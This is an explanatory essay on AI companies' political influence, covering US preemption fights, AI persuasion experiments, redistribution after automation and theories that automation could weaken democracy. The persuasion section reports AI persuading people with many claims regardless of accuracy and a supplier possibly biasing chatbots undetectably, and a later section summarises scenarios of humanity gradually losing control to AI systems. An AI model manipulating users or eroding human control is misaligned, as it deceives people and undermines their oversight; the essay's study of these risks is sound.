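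The camp that spent more on AI politics therefore lost, but the race is weak evidence of the money's effect. Lasher was always the favourite. The district's retiring congressman and the state's governor both endorsed him, and Bloomberg alone put in more money than Leading the Future spent. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him better known, since he became a national figure before the vote (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

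Leading the Future's advertisements criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a technology company that does immigration enforcement work for the government. One of the super PAC's donors co-founded Palantir. The group evidently thought that criticising Bores's work there would sway more voters than attacking AI regulation.

A candidate's defeat can influence other politicians even if the spending against the candidate did not cause it. Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. The cryptocurrency industry took a similar approach in 2024, when its super PAC spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. But Lasher did not seem intimidated. In his victory speech, he promised not to take cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race.

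### The fight over state AI laws

Since 2025, much of the technology industry has wanted Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws (known as preemption). Companies argue that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive and slow them down. Critics reply that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so blocking the states could leave very few rules in place.

In 2025 a large budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) says Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, played a key role in defeating it. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to another unrelated bill and failed again.

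On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however. The Justice Department had set up the task force by January, but by May several agencies had stalled on other parts of the order, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).

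In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for much of what the industry wanted. The proposal would bar states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when others used their products unlawfully. States would keep general laws on fraud and child protection, and local control over where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

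In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed a compromise that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have to hire independent auditors every six months and could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill they introduced in July was narrower and would have stopped states from adding obligations for AI developers on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports.

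The midterms further weakened the industry's position. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this as part of a series of setbacks for technology companies. The governor of Connecticut had also signed a broad AI law after an industry group asked him to veto it.

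By early December 2026, the industry had an executive order and a sympathetic White House proposal, but no federal law. It had done better in Colorado. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI law, and the legislature replaced it before any court ruled. The privacy group EPIC says the new version removes many of the safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The industry also benefits while Congress passes nothing, because the largest developers face no federal audits or fines of the kind Obernolte and Trahan proposed.

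Judging by this record, AI companies do not dictate policy. They had the president on their side and still lost a near-unanimous vote in a Senate that his party controlled. But preemption was a prominent issue, and it united many state officials of both parties against the companies. At a panel on 1 December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objected even to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

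### Access, expertise and media

Nvidia has done better on an issue that one person could decide. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months for permission to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD. But none had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

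The president can also influence the company. Huang resigned in November during a scandal, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the directors. Political leaders therefore have some control over Nvidia, but a president's private pressure on a board is not a democratic check. The affair also gave members of both parties more reason to push for tighter limits on chip exports, and Nvidia began looking for Democratic lobbyists.

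Companies also gain influence through their expertise. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. A legislator's staff can see that the estimate serves the industry's interests, but they may lack the time or knowledge to produce a better one. This lack could be a greater problem in an emergency. Members of a new AI caucus in the House plan to draw on their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community when an AI system malfunctions.

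Some owners of AI companies can also reach voters through media they control, as Musk can through the social network X, which his company SpaceX owns. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, gives a rough idea of how much a media owner can sway elections. It compared American towns that had Fox News on cable by 2000 with towns that did not, and estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. An effect of that size could decide a close election but not overcome a large majority.

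### Can AI persuade voters?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against unusually persuasive people. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

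| Persuader | Average shift, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 to 14 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI systems that had beaten them.

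AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were very poor at noticing which were false.

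In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence. Giving away real money is better evidence than a survey answer, but giving up part of a small bonus is still much easier than abandoning a political party.

The setting differs from a campaign. Participants were paid to take part and typically talked for 14 minutes, whereas most voters ignore political messages. Participants also heard only one side and discussed policies rather than candidates. Among people who answered again, typically ten months later, the shift due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift due to humans was no longer detectable. A campaign could partly avoid this fading by talking to people just before they vote.

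Getting people's attention is probably a greater obstacle than persuading them. If a campaign messaged a million voters and 1% stayed for a full conversation, AI would have to change the votes of one in ten of those 10,000 people to gain 1,000 votes. But an AI company with a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, and some of them ask the chatbot about politics.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power even if every campaign could use it. A supplier could decide which positions its models argue for, without buying advertisements or openly supporting a candidate. Researchers and competitors could test a public chatbot for bias, but a slight bias that appeared only with some users would be hard to detect. The experiments show that AI could persuade people in this way, but they do not show that any company has tried it.

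### How much does rivalry protect the public?

AI companies and their investors often back opposing sides, which limits their influence. People linked to OpenAI gave money to oppose Bores, while Anthropic gave money to support him. Candidates who favour regulation can therefore find wealthy allies, and each side has a motive to expose what the other is doing.

AI companies check each other's political influence only on the issues on which they disagree. Most of them would benefit from cheaper electricity for data centres or a right to train models on copyrighted work without paying for it. No AI company has much reason to fund the opposition on these issues, so opposition would have to come from residents, writers or other industries.

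Taxes may be a partial exception. In April Bores proposed to tax AI use and shares in frontier AI companies, and to give the money to people who had lost work. Groups partly funded by Anthropic continued to support him. This suggests that a company will tolerate a threat to its profits for the sake of other goals, but the evidence is weak because one new member of Congress could not have passed such a tax.

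Rivalry between AI companies can also leave everyone else with less influence. If two AI camps each spend $50 million, a candidate may need one of them as a sponsor, and a union or consumer group with $1 million will find it harder to get noticed. The companies' dispute then also affects which questions politicians discuss.

The protection would be weakest in the situation that worries Hadshar most, where one company gains a lasting lead or merges with its main competitor. That company would have more to gain from lobbying and more money to spend on it, and voters would have fewer independent AI systems to check its chatbot's answers against.

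## Would voters in a democracy allow mass poverty?

A company that can win a fight over an export licence may still be unable to make most voters accept poverty. If most people lost their jobs to AI, they would still have their votes, and they would vastly outnumber the people who control AI companies. Output would be larger than ever, so the government would have more to share out. A party that offered people a share of that output should beat a party that offered nothing, and the losing party would soon make a similar offer. Voters would only need to notice that their income had gone, even if they were not generous and knew little about AI.

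Sharing the wealth from AI might also be fairly cheap. Giving each of about 340 million Americans $16,000 a year, roughly the official poverty line for someone living alone, would cost $5.4 trillion. That is about 18% of GDP and slightly more than the federal government collected in fiscal year 2025. If output tripled, the same payment would take about 6% of GDP. The owners of AI could pay for it and still be far richer than they are now.

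Trammell and Patel predict extreme inequality after full automation, but they expect redistribution to get easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, and this reason weakens once machines do the work. People also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages, so they may be more willing to tax it.

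### A model of the middle voter

Economists often formalise this argument with a model that Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published in 1981. In a simple version, everyone pays the same share t of their income in tax, and the government divides the money equally. Y is average income and y is one voter's own income. Taxes also cause waste, because people work less or spend effort on avoiding them. If the waste is half the square of t, as a share of average income, the voter ends up with

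(1 − t)·y + t·Y − (t²/2)·Y

Raising t slightly costs the voter y for each unit of tax and brings in Y, but it also adds t·Y of waste. The voter therefore wants t to rise until Y − y = t·Y, which gives

t = 1 − y/Y

Poorer voters want higher taxes. If voters are ranked by income, the one in the middle (the median voter) has the deciding vote, because everyone poorer will join her against a tax rate lower than she wants, and everyone richer will join her against a higher one.

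| Median voter's own income, compared with the average | Tax rate she wants | Her income afterwards, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 74.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 50.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

The 70% row is close to the United States today, where the median household's income is about 70% of the average. If AI cut the median voter's own income to 10% of the average, she would vote for a tax rate of 90%.

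The table also shows why the counterargument depends on economic growth as well as votes. If AI eliminated all of the median voter's earnings but left total output unchanged, her income would fall from 74.5% to 50% of the average, even at her preferred tax rate. Output would have to rise by about half before any tax rate could fully compensate her. If output tripled, a tax rate of 29% would be enough, slightly lower than the rate she wanted before she lost her job.

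In the model, everyone votes, and only for the policy that pays them most. The tax rate is the only issue, so a party cannot win poor voters with a promise about crime or immigration and then keep taxes low. The winning party enacts the tax rate it promised, and rich people cannot buy a different policy or move their income abroad. The waste formula probably understates losses at high tax rates, since a government that tried to take all income would likely lose far more than half of it.

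Even under these assumptions, more inequality does not always lead to higher taxes. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) compares two societies, each made up of three equally large groups. The groups' incomes are 2, 3 and 7 in the first society and 0, 4 and 8 in the second, so average income is 4 in both. The middle group in the first society earns 3 and wants a 25% tax. In the second, less equal society, the middle group already earns the average and wants no tax, so the third of the population with no income is outvoted.

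### What happened when more people could vote

Government support for the poor grew greatly after most adults gained the vote, but the growth often took decades. In *Growing Public* (2004), the economic historian Peter Lindert found that rich countries typically spent less than 1% of national income on pensions, poor relief and other social transfers in 1910, and about 20% by 1980. Ageing populations and rising incomes explain part of the increase. In Britain, most men could vote from 1884, but the state did not pay its first old-age pensions until 1909. The House of Lords then rejected a budget that would have raised taxes on the rich, partly to fund the pensions. It gave way only after a general election.

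Better evidence that votes themselves matter comes from the United States, where women gained the vote at different times in different states. The economist Grant Miller (2008) found that local spending on public health rose soon after women could vote, and that child mortality fell by 8% to 15%. But governments that didn't answer to voters have also introduced welfare. Otto von Bismarck's Germany set up health insurance in 1883 and pensions in 1889, partly to draw workers away from socialism.

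The New Deal of the 1930s is closer to the situation AI might create. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed by 1933. Voters removed President Herbert Hoover in November 1932, and Franklin Roosevelt's government began paying for relief within three months of taking office. By January 1934 it employed more than 4 million people on public works. In 1935 Congress created national pensions and unemployment insurance.

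However, this federal relief began three and a half years after the stock market crash. The 1935 law also left out farm and domestic workers, which excluded about two-thirds of Black workers. Many of them lived in southern states that stopped them from voting. Historians disagree about whether the main reason for the exclusion was racism or the difficulty of collecting contributions from farm and domestic workers. The record fits the counterargument quite well, but it also suggests that people who cannot vote may get much less help.

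### The pandemic payments

The United States responded much faster in 2020. President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March and signed a relief law two weeks later, after the Senate passed it 96 to 0. The law gave most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The first payments reached bank accounts in mid-April, when unemployment was nearly 15%. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that more than two-thirds of unemployed workers eligible for benefits could receive more than they had earned at work.

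The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, which counts taxes and government benefits, shows the effect.

| Year | Share of all Americans in poverty | Share of children in poverty |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11.8% | 12.6% |
| 2020 | 9.1% | 9.7% |
| 2021 | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| 2022 | 12.4% | 12.4% |

US poverty fell in 2020 during the worst job losses since the Great Depression. The Census Bureau calculated that direct payments to households alone lifted 11.7 million people out of poverty that year. A Republican president and Senate agreed on the payments with a Democratic House, so this kind of help does not require a left-wing government. This response is the best modern evidence that a rich democracy would act if most of its people suddenly lost their incomes.

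Pandemic relief is weaker evidence that the help would last. Everyone could see the cause of the job losses, few people blamed the unemployed, and politicians expected the emergency to end. Congress also borrowed the money, so it did not have to decide who would pay. The 2021 increase in the child tax credit, which paid parents up to $300 a month per child, was a better test of lasting support. It expired after one year because all 50 Republican senators and one Democrat, Joe Manchin, would not extend it. Child poverty then more than doubled. Payments to people whom AI had replaced would have to continue for decades, and some powerful group would have to pay the taxes.

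### Why democracies prevent famine but tolerate hunger

The economist Amartya Sen claimed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. His explanation differs from the median-voter model because a famine rarely affects more than 5% to 10% of a population, so its victims could not win an election by themselves. He argued that democratic governments still prevent famines because newspapers report starvation, opposition parties blame the government for it, and preventing it costs relatively little.

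India is his main example. A famine in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, killed 2 to 3 million people. Independent India has had severe droughts but no famine on that scale. When crops failed in the state of Maharashtra in 1973, the authorities created temporary jobs for about 5 million people so they could earn wages to buy food. By contrast, a famine in China from 1958 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people, and the country had no free newspapers or opposition parties that could force the government to change its policies.

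Several cases are disputed. The political scientist Olivier Rubin pointed out in 2009 that hunger killed people in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005. Sudan had an elected government when a famine struck the south during a civil war in 1988. Defenders of Sen reply that some of these crises killed too few people to count as famines, or that the countries were not functioning democracies. Each reply may be reasonable, but such replies become less convincing if defenders reject every counterexample.

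Sen himself stressed how much ordinary hunger democratic India tolerated. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India had 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's lower normal death rate. On that basis, everyday deprivation killed more people in India every eight years than had died in China's famine. Hunger remains common in India. A government survey from 2019 to 2021 found that 35.5% of children under five were stunted, meaning too short for their age, usually because of long-term undernourishment.

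A sudden wave of AI layoffs would resemble a famine politically, because journalists would report it and an opposition party could campaign on it. A slow fall in wages might be more like chronic hunger, which never becomes much worse in any particular week. But India was very poor, and a country made rich by AI could pay for help much more easily.

### Does democracy reduce inequality?

Acemoglu and colleagues tested the broader prediction by comparing countries that became democratic with countries that did not, using annual data from 184 countries between 1960 and 2010. In the long run, democracy increased tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16%, so a country that would otherwise have collected 20% of GDP would collect about 23%. They found no robust effect on inequality, but poor data on inequality may have hidden one.

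Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest several reasons why democracy might not reduce inequality. Elites who lose formal power may spend more on lobbying or on controlling political parties. Middle-class voters may direct benefits to themselves instead of the poor. Democracy can also open careers to people whom the old regime had excluded, and some of them become much richer than others. That probably contributed to rising inequality in South Africa after apartheid. Inequality also tended to rise after democratisation in countries where a few people owned most of the land, which they interpret as a sign that landowners had partly captured the new democracy. Owners of data centres and robots might be able to capture a democracy in the same way.

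The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage likewise concluded that democracy has historically had little effect on inequality of wealth, according to a press release on Newswise. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016) they argued that governments taxed the wealthy most heavily around the two world wars, when they were conscripting millions of ordinary people and many voters thought the rich should make a sacrifice too. Poorer voters' greater numbers were not enough on their own to bring high taxes on the rich.

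Bonica, McCarty and colleagues (2013), in *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?*, consider the United States, where most of the gains from rising inequality had gone to the top 1% or even the top 0.01%. They explore five possible reasons why the other 99% did not vote to take more of it back:

- Republicans and many Democrats came to favour freer markets and lower taxes on high incomes.
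- Poor people voted less often, and many immigrants could not vote, so the average voter was richer than the average resident.
- Rising incomes made many people feel less need for government support.
- Rich people used donations, lobbying and jobs for former officials to influence policy.
- Political institutions made politicians less accountable to the majority, and polarisation caused gridlock.

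Mass unemployment would reverse the effect of rising incomes and might change what the parties believe, as it did in the 1930s. Gridlock would probably remain, and it protects existing policies. That would help pensioners, whose benefits continue unless Congress changes the law, more than people who needed a new programme.

None of these studies shows that democracies let most of their people become destitute. A country can become more unequal while its poorest citizens get richer. The rise in tax revenue that Acemoglu and colleagues found is also consistent with democracies spending more on their people. But the studies do suggest that voters would let the owners of AI keep most of their wealth.

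### What people want done about AI

Polls in 2026 found a lot of support for sharing the profits from AI. Just Capital, a non-profit that surveys Americans about business, reports that nearly every group's first choice was a direct cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest adults preferred public ownership stakes, transfers of shares, and investment in retraining and AI safety. Company leaders instead favoured spending the gains on research and development (72%) and returns to shareholders (54%). The share of the public that expected AI to help economic growth rose from 47% in autumn 2025 to 59% in summer 2026, but Just Capital also found continuing concern about large-scale job losses.

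Workers' expectations of AI differ sharply by income. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reports on a survey by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative. In the survey, 40% of workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19% of those earning less than $50,000.

People who want a share of the gains from AI do not necessarily want cash from the government. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti describes polling that asked who should own robots and AI systems. The most popular answer was that every citizen should own an equal share, but Americans preferred guaranteed jobs to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In *Americans favor predistributive over redistributive economic policies*, Broska, Kamphorst and Willer note that taxes and transfers get less support in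 the United States than in many other Western democracies. "Predistributive" policies, such as a higher minimum wage, reduce inequality before taxes and transfers, but they would do little for people whom no one would hire.

Surveys also tend to overstate support for a hypothetical tax on someone else's profits. Opponents have not yet spent millions of dollars telling these voters that the tax would raise prices or help China.

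### Does learning about automation change people's politics?

Researchers can test this by giving some information to randomly chosen participants and comparing their political views with the other participants'. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among participants who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

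The other participants each read one of three made-up political statements about automation and AI. The pessimistic statement, which promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. The optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points, and the balanced one raised it by 4 points. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, so hearing about the subject may matter more than hearing that it is bad news.

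But the statements did not get people to act. The survey offered participants real online petitions about AI policy. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share willing to sign by about 3 percentage points, and the pessimistic statement did not add much support. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have not made AI a central issue. Their discussion paper has not been peer reviewed, and attitudes may have changed since 2024.

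Fear of AI may also lead people to demand something other than redistribution. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of language models doing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos raised support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for conventional redistribution. But in an earlier experiment, Golin and Rauh found that telling workers how likely their occupation was to lose jobs changed the levels of taxes and handouts they wanted, and made them more likely to say they would join a union. The effects came mostly from people who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought.

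Many people do not expect automation to hurt them personally. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that a majority of people in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 preprint about Western Europe, found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI supported redistribution less. It attributes this to workers expecting AI to make them more productive and raise their pay.

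These experiments measure reactions to a message or a video while nearly everyone still has a job. Losing a salary is a much stronger reason to change one's vote, so the small effects are weak evidence of how people would vote in a real collapse. The experiments are better evidence of whether voters will demand protection before a collapse, and so far they do not suggest a strong movement for it.

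### When the losers are a minority

The counterargument works best if most people lose their incomes at about the same time. Suppose instead that 4% of those still in work permanently lost their livelihood each year. After ten years, a third of people would have lost theirs, and after 17 years they would be a majority. Until then, they would need votes from people who still had jobs.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into those whose work AI complements and those it can replace. Because AI raises total output, the gains are large enough to make everyone better off. But in the paper's simplified model, the money for replaced workers comes from workers whose wages have risen, and they might vote against these payments. Similarly, in the society with incomes of 0, 4 and 8, the middle group had no reason to help the poorest.

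Job losses could also reach office workers well before manual workers. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that manual labour might become more valuable for a while, because people have hands and robots are still limited. She sees this as a possible chance to strengthen democratic institutions while many workers have more leverage. But an electrician whose pay had doubled might see little need for stronger institutions, and might oppose higher taxes to support unemployed accountants.

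Working people would still have a selfish reason to support the unemployed. At a 4% annual risk, someone with a job today has about a one-in-three chance of losing it within ten years. Insurance against that would appeal to them, just as people vote for public health care before they fall ill. It would appeal less to workers who expect AI to raise their pay, as the exposed workers in Western Europe do. Their pay may rise for some years before they lose their jobs as AI improves.

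### Voters outside the countries that own AI

A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to an AI system owned by a company in California. She can vote for a Philippine government that promises to support her, but she cannot vote for the US Congress, which has much more power to tax the company. If many of her neighbours lost their jobs too, her own government would have more people to support and less income to tax.

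A rich country without leading AI companies would have a milder version of this problem. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models Britain and separates the profits of foreign-owned AI from the ordinary returns on physical robots. Britain can tax the returns on a robot in a Birmingham warehouse, but a foreign company can move the profit from its software elsewhere.

Investors can, in effect, move their robots to another country by building the next ones there. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor who starts with equal amounts of capital in two countries and then, after one raises its taxes, puts all new investment in the other. If the return is 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about a decade; if it is 100%, this takes less than a year. Very fast growth would give voters more to share, but it would also make a national tax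 easier for owners to escape.

Countries could agree on a common tax, but rich countries have rarely shared much of their income with poor ones. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in aid, less than half of the United Nations target of 0.7%. Hadshar thinks AI could lead to generous redistribution within rich countries while people in poor countries starve. This could happen even if every government did what its own voters wanted.

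### Poverty and having a say

Hadshar accepts much of the counterargument as it applies to rich democracies. She expects some redistribution by default, and thinks a complete lack of it would be likely only if AI companies with bad intentions captured governments very quickly. But in the scenario she described to Qureshi, people are well provided for and still have no say in the most important decisions.

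The median-voter model cannot rule out a few companies escaping democratic control, because voters in it choose only the tax rate. They could get the rate they wanted while the companies decided everything else. They would also depend on continued payments from the government. A worker whose employer cuts her pay can strike or look for another job, but someone whose only income comes from the state can do neither. She can vote for another party, but that protects her only if elections still determine what the government does.

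## Would governments still answer to people whose work they no longer needed?

An election matters only if the losers leave office and officials obey the winners. According to one theory of democracy, rulers accept election results largely because they depend on the public. They need workers to produce something they can tax, taxpayers who mostly pay without resisting, and soldiers, police and clerks to carry out orders. Any of these people can refuse. Railway workers can stop the trains, and a ruler may quickly lose power if soldiers join a protest. If machines did all this work, the public would lose that leverage, and a government might find it much easier to ignore the vote.

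### Why elites conceded the vote

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson gave the theory its best-known form in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their account, a rich minority governs at first. The poor majority could overthrow it only occasionally, when many people are angry and organised at the same time, such as after a lost war or in a severe recession. The rich can promise to share their wealth, but they have little reason to keep paying once the threat has passed. If a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, and the rich give away a fifth of their income in that year alone, they give away only 2% over the decade. The vote is a more believable offer, because it lets the poor tax the rich in quiet years too.

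The rich can also use force, so they compare the cost of repression with the cost of democracy. Suppose democracy would cost them 30% of their income in taxes, while crushing a revolt would cost 40%, because they would have to pay a large army and their factories would stand idle. They would concede the vote. If machines ran both the factories and the army, repression might cost only 5%, and they would refuse. A rich minority considering a coup against a democracy would make the same comparison.

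European history gives this theory some support. Earl Grey, whose government widened the British franchise in 1832 after serious riots, said he was reforming to prevent a revolution. The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that European countries between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. But the theory explains women's suffrage less well, since women in many places won the vote without threatening a revolt. Some politicians also extended the vote because they expected the new voters to support them.

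### How AI might remove the public's leverage

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to reverse this bargain. They take the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They expect the following sequence:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, starting with junior office staff and moving up to the executives.
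2. Governments collect less tax from wages and more from AI companies and the businesses that use AI.
3. Schools and other public services no longer pay for themselves by making people more productive, so governments cut them.
4. People with no income and no skills that anyone needs cannot force the government to change course.

They also think competition between countries would discourage generosity, since a government that taxed AI companies to support its people might fall behind one that didn't. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The United States is still far from Saudi Arabia's position, because individual income tax brings in more than half of federal receipts.

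The third step is the weakest. Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people: people bring in money, and they can remove a government through votes or revolt. AI would eliminate only the first reason. A finance minister who closed schools because they no longer raised tax revenue would probably lose her seat, even if the closures saved money in the long run. The argument therefore still needs to explain how votes would stop constraining governments.

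*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the explicit ways people influence a state, such as voting, from the implicit influence they have because the state cannot run without them. In the paper's scenario, which nobody would have to plan, governments would adopt AI because it is cheaper than officials and does not challenge orders, and because rival countries are adopting it. AI companies would then supply much of the tax revenue, automated systems would do much of the policing, and AI would help to draft and interpret laws. Ministers would still win elections, but they would rely on advice that neither they nor the voters could check. Redistribution would protect people's incomes, but it would also give the government economic leverage over citizens whose taxes it no longer needed.

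Kulveit and colleagues ultimately worry that humanity could lose control to AI systems as a whole, but their account of the state applies just as well if a few people own those systems and the systems obey them. The account requires AI to replace people in nearly every important role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while governments still needed nurses, police officers and judges, the public would keep much of its leverage.

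### What oil has done to democracy

The closest real examples are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource or a few companies rather than from taxes on their people's work. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil money makes such states less democratic.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted how democratic a country would be five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10 (most democratic). It used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and controlled for each country's earlier rating, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to a group of mostly rich industrial countries. Fuel exports worth 40% of GDP predicted a rating about 1.4 points lower than that of a similar country with no fuel exports. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

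He considered three explanations, which closely resemble the fears about AI. A government with oil can tax people lightly and spend generously, so they demand less say. It can also buy a larger army and police force. And economic growth based on oil may not give people the education and specialised skills that would increase their bargaining power.

However, Ross reported in a footnote that the relationship between oil and democracy disappeared when he effectively compared each country only with its own past. Oil exporters might therefore be undemocratic for some older reason, such as a colonial history that also left them with few other industries.

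Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, pursued this objection with data going back to 1800. They plotted resource income against level of democracy over time for 53 countries that depended on oil or minerals. In eight countries, democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher. In 19 the two rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. Their statistical tests, some of which covered 163 countries, found no long-run harm to democracy.

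Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They argued that it was a mistake to study oil states without a comparison group, because these states could become more democratic and still be held back by oil if other countries were democratising faster. They also argued that the effect of oil had changed. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

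The timing fits Andersen and Ross's argument. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person a year as producers, the rate for the other countries was five times as high.

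Their explanation is plausible, but they could not prove that the nationalisations caused the change. The size of the effect depends on when they assume it began. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they dated it to 1984. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and civil rights. But in Latin America, dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, which draws on work by the political scientist Thad Dunning.

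Andersen and Ross cite other studies that found oil helps dictatorships survive but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies. The oil record therefore gives more reason to worry that AI would strengthen today's dictatorships than that it would destroy democracy in the United States or Europe.

### Norway, Alaska and Oman

Norway is the usual example of a country that handled oil well. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a critical press, when it discovered oil in the late 1960s. It has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but its government has always needed its people's work. Most Norwegians still work and pay tax, and about 70% of government revenue comes from sources other than oil.

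Alaska came closer in one respect, because it abolished its income tax in 1980 and for decades got most of its general revenue from oil. In 1976 voters had approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982 it has used some of those earnings to pay an equal yearly dividend to residents, including children, who have lived there for a full calendar year. Under the formula in state law, the total payout is about half of the fund's average yearly earnings over the previous five years. If earnings averaged $2.4 billion a year, for example, 600,000 recipients would each get about $2,000.

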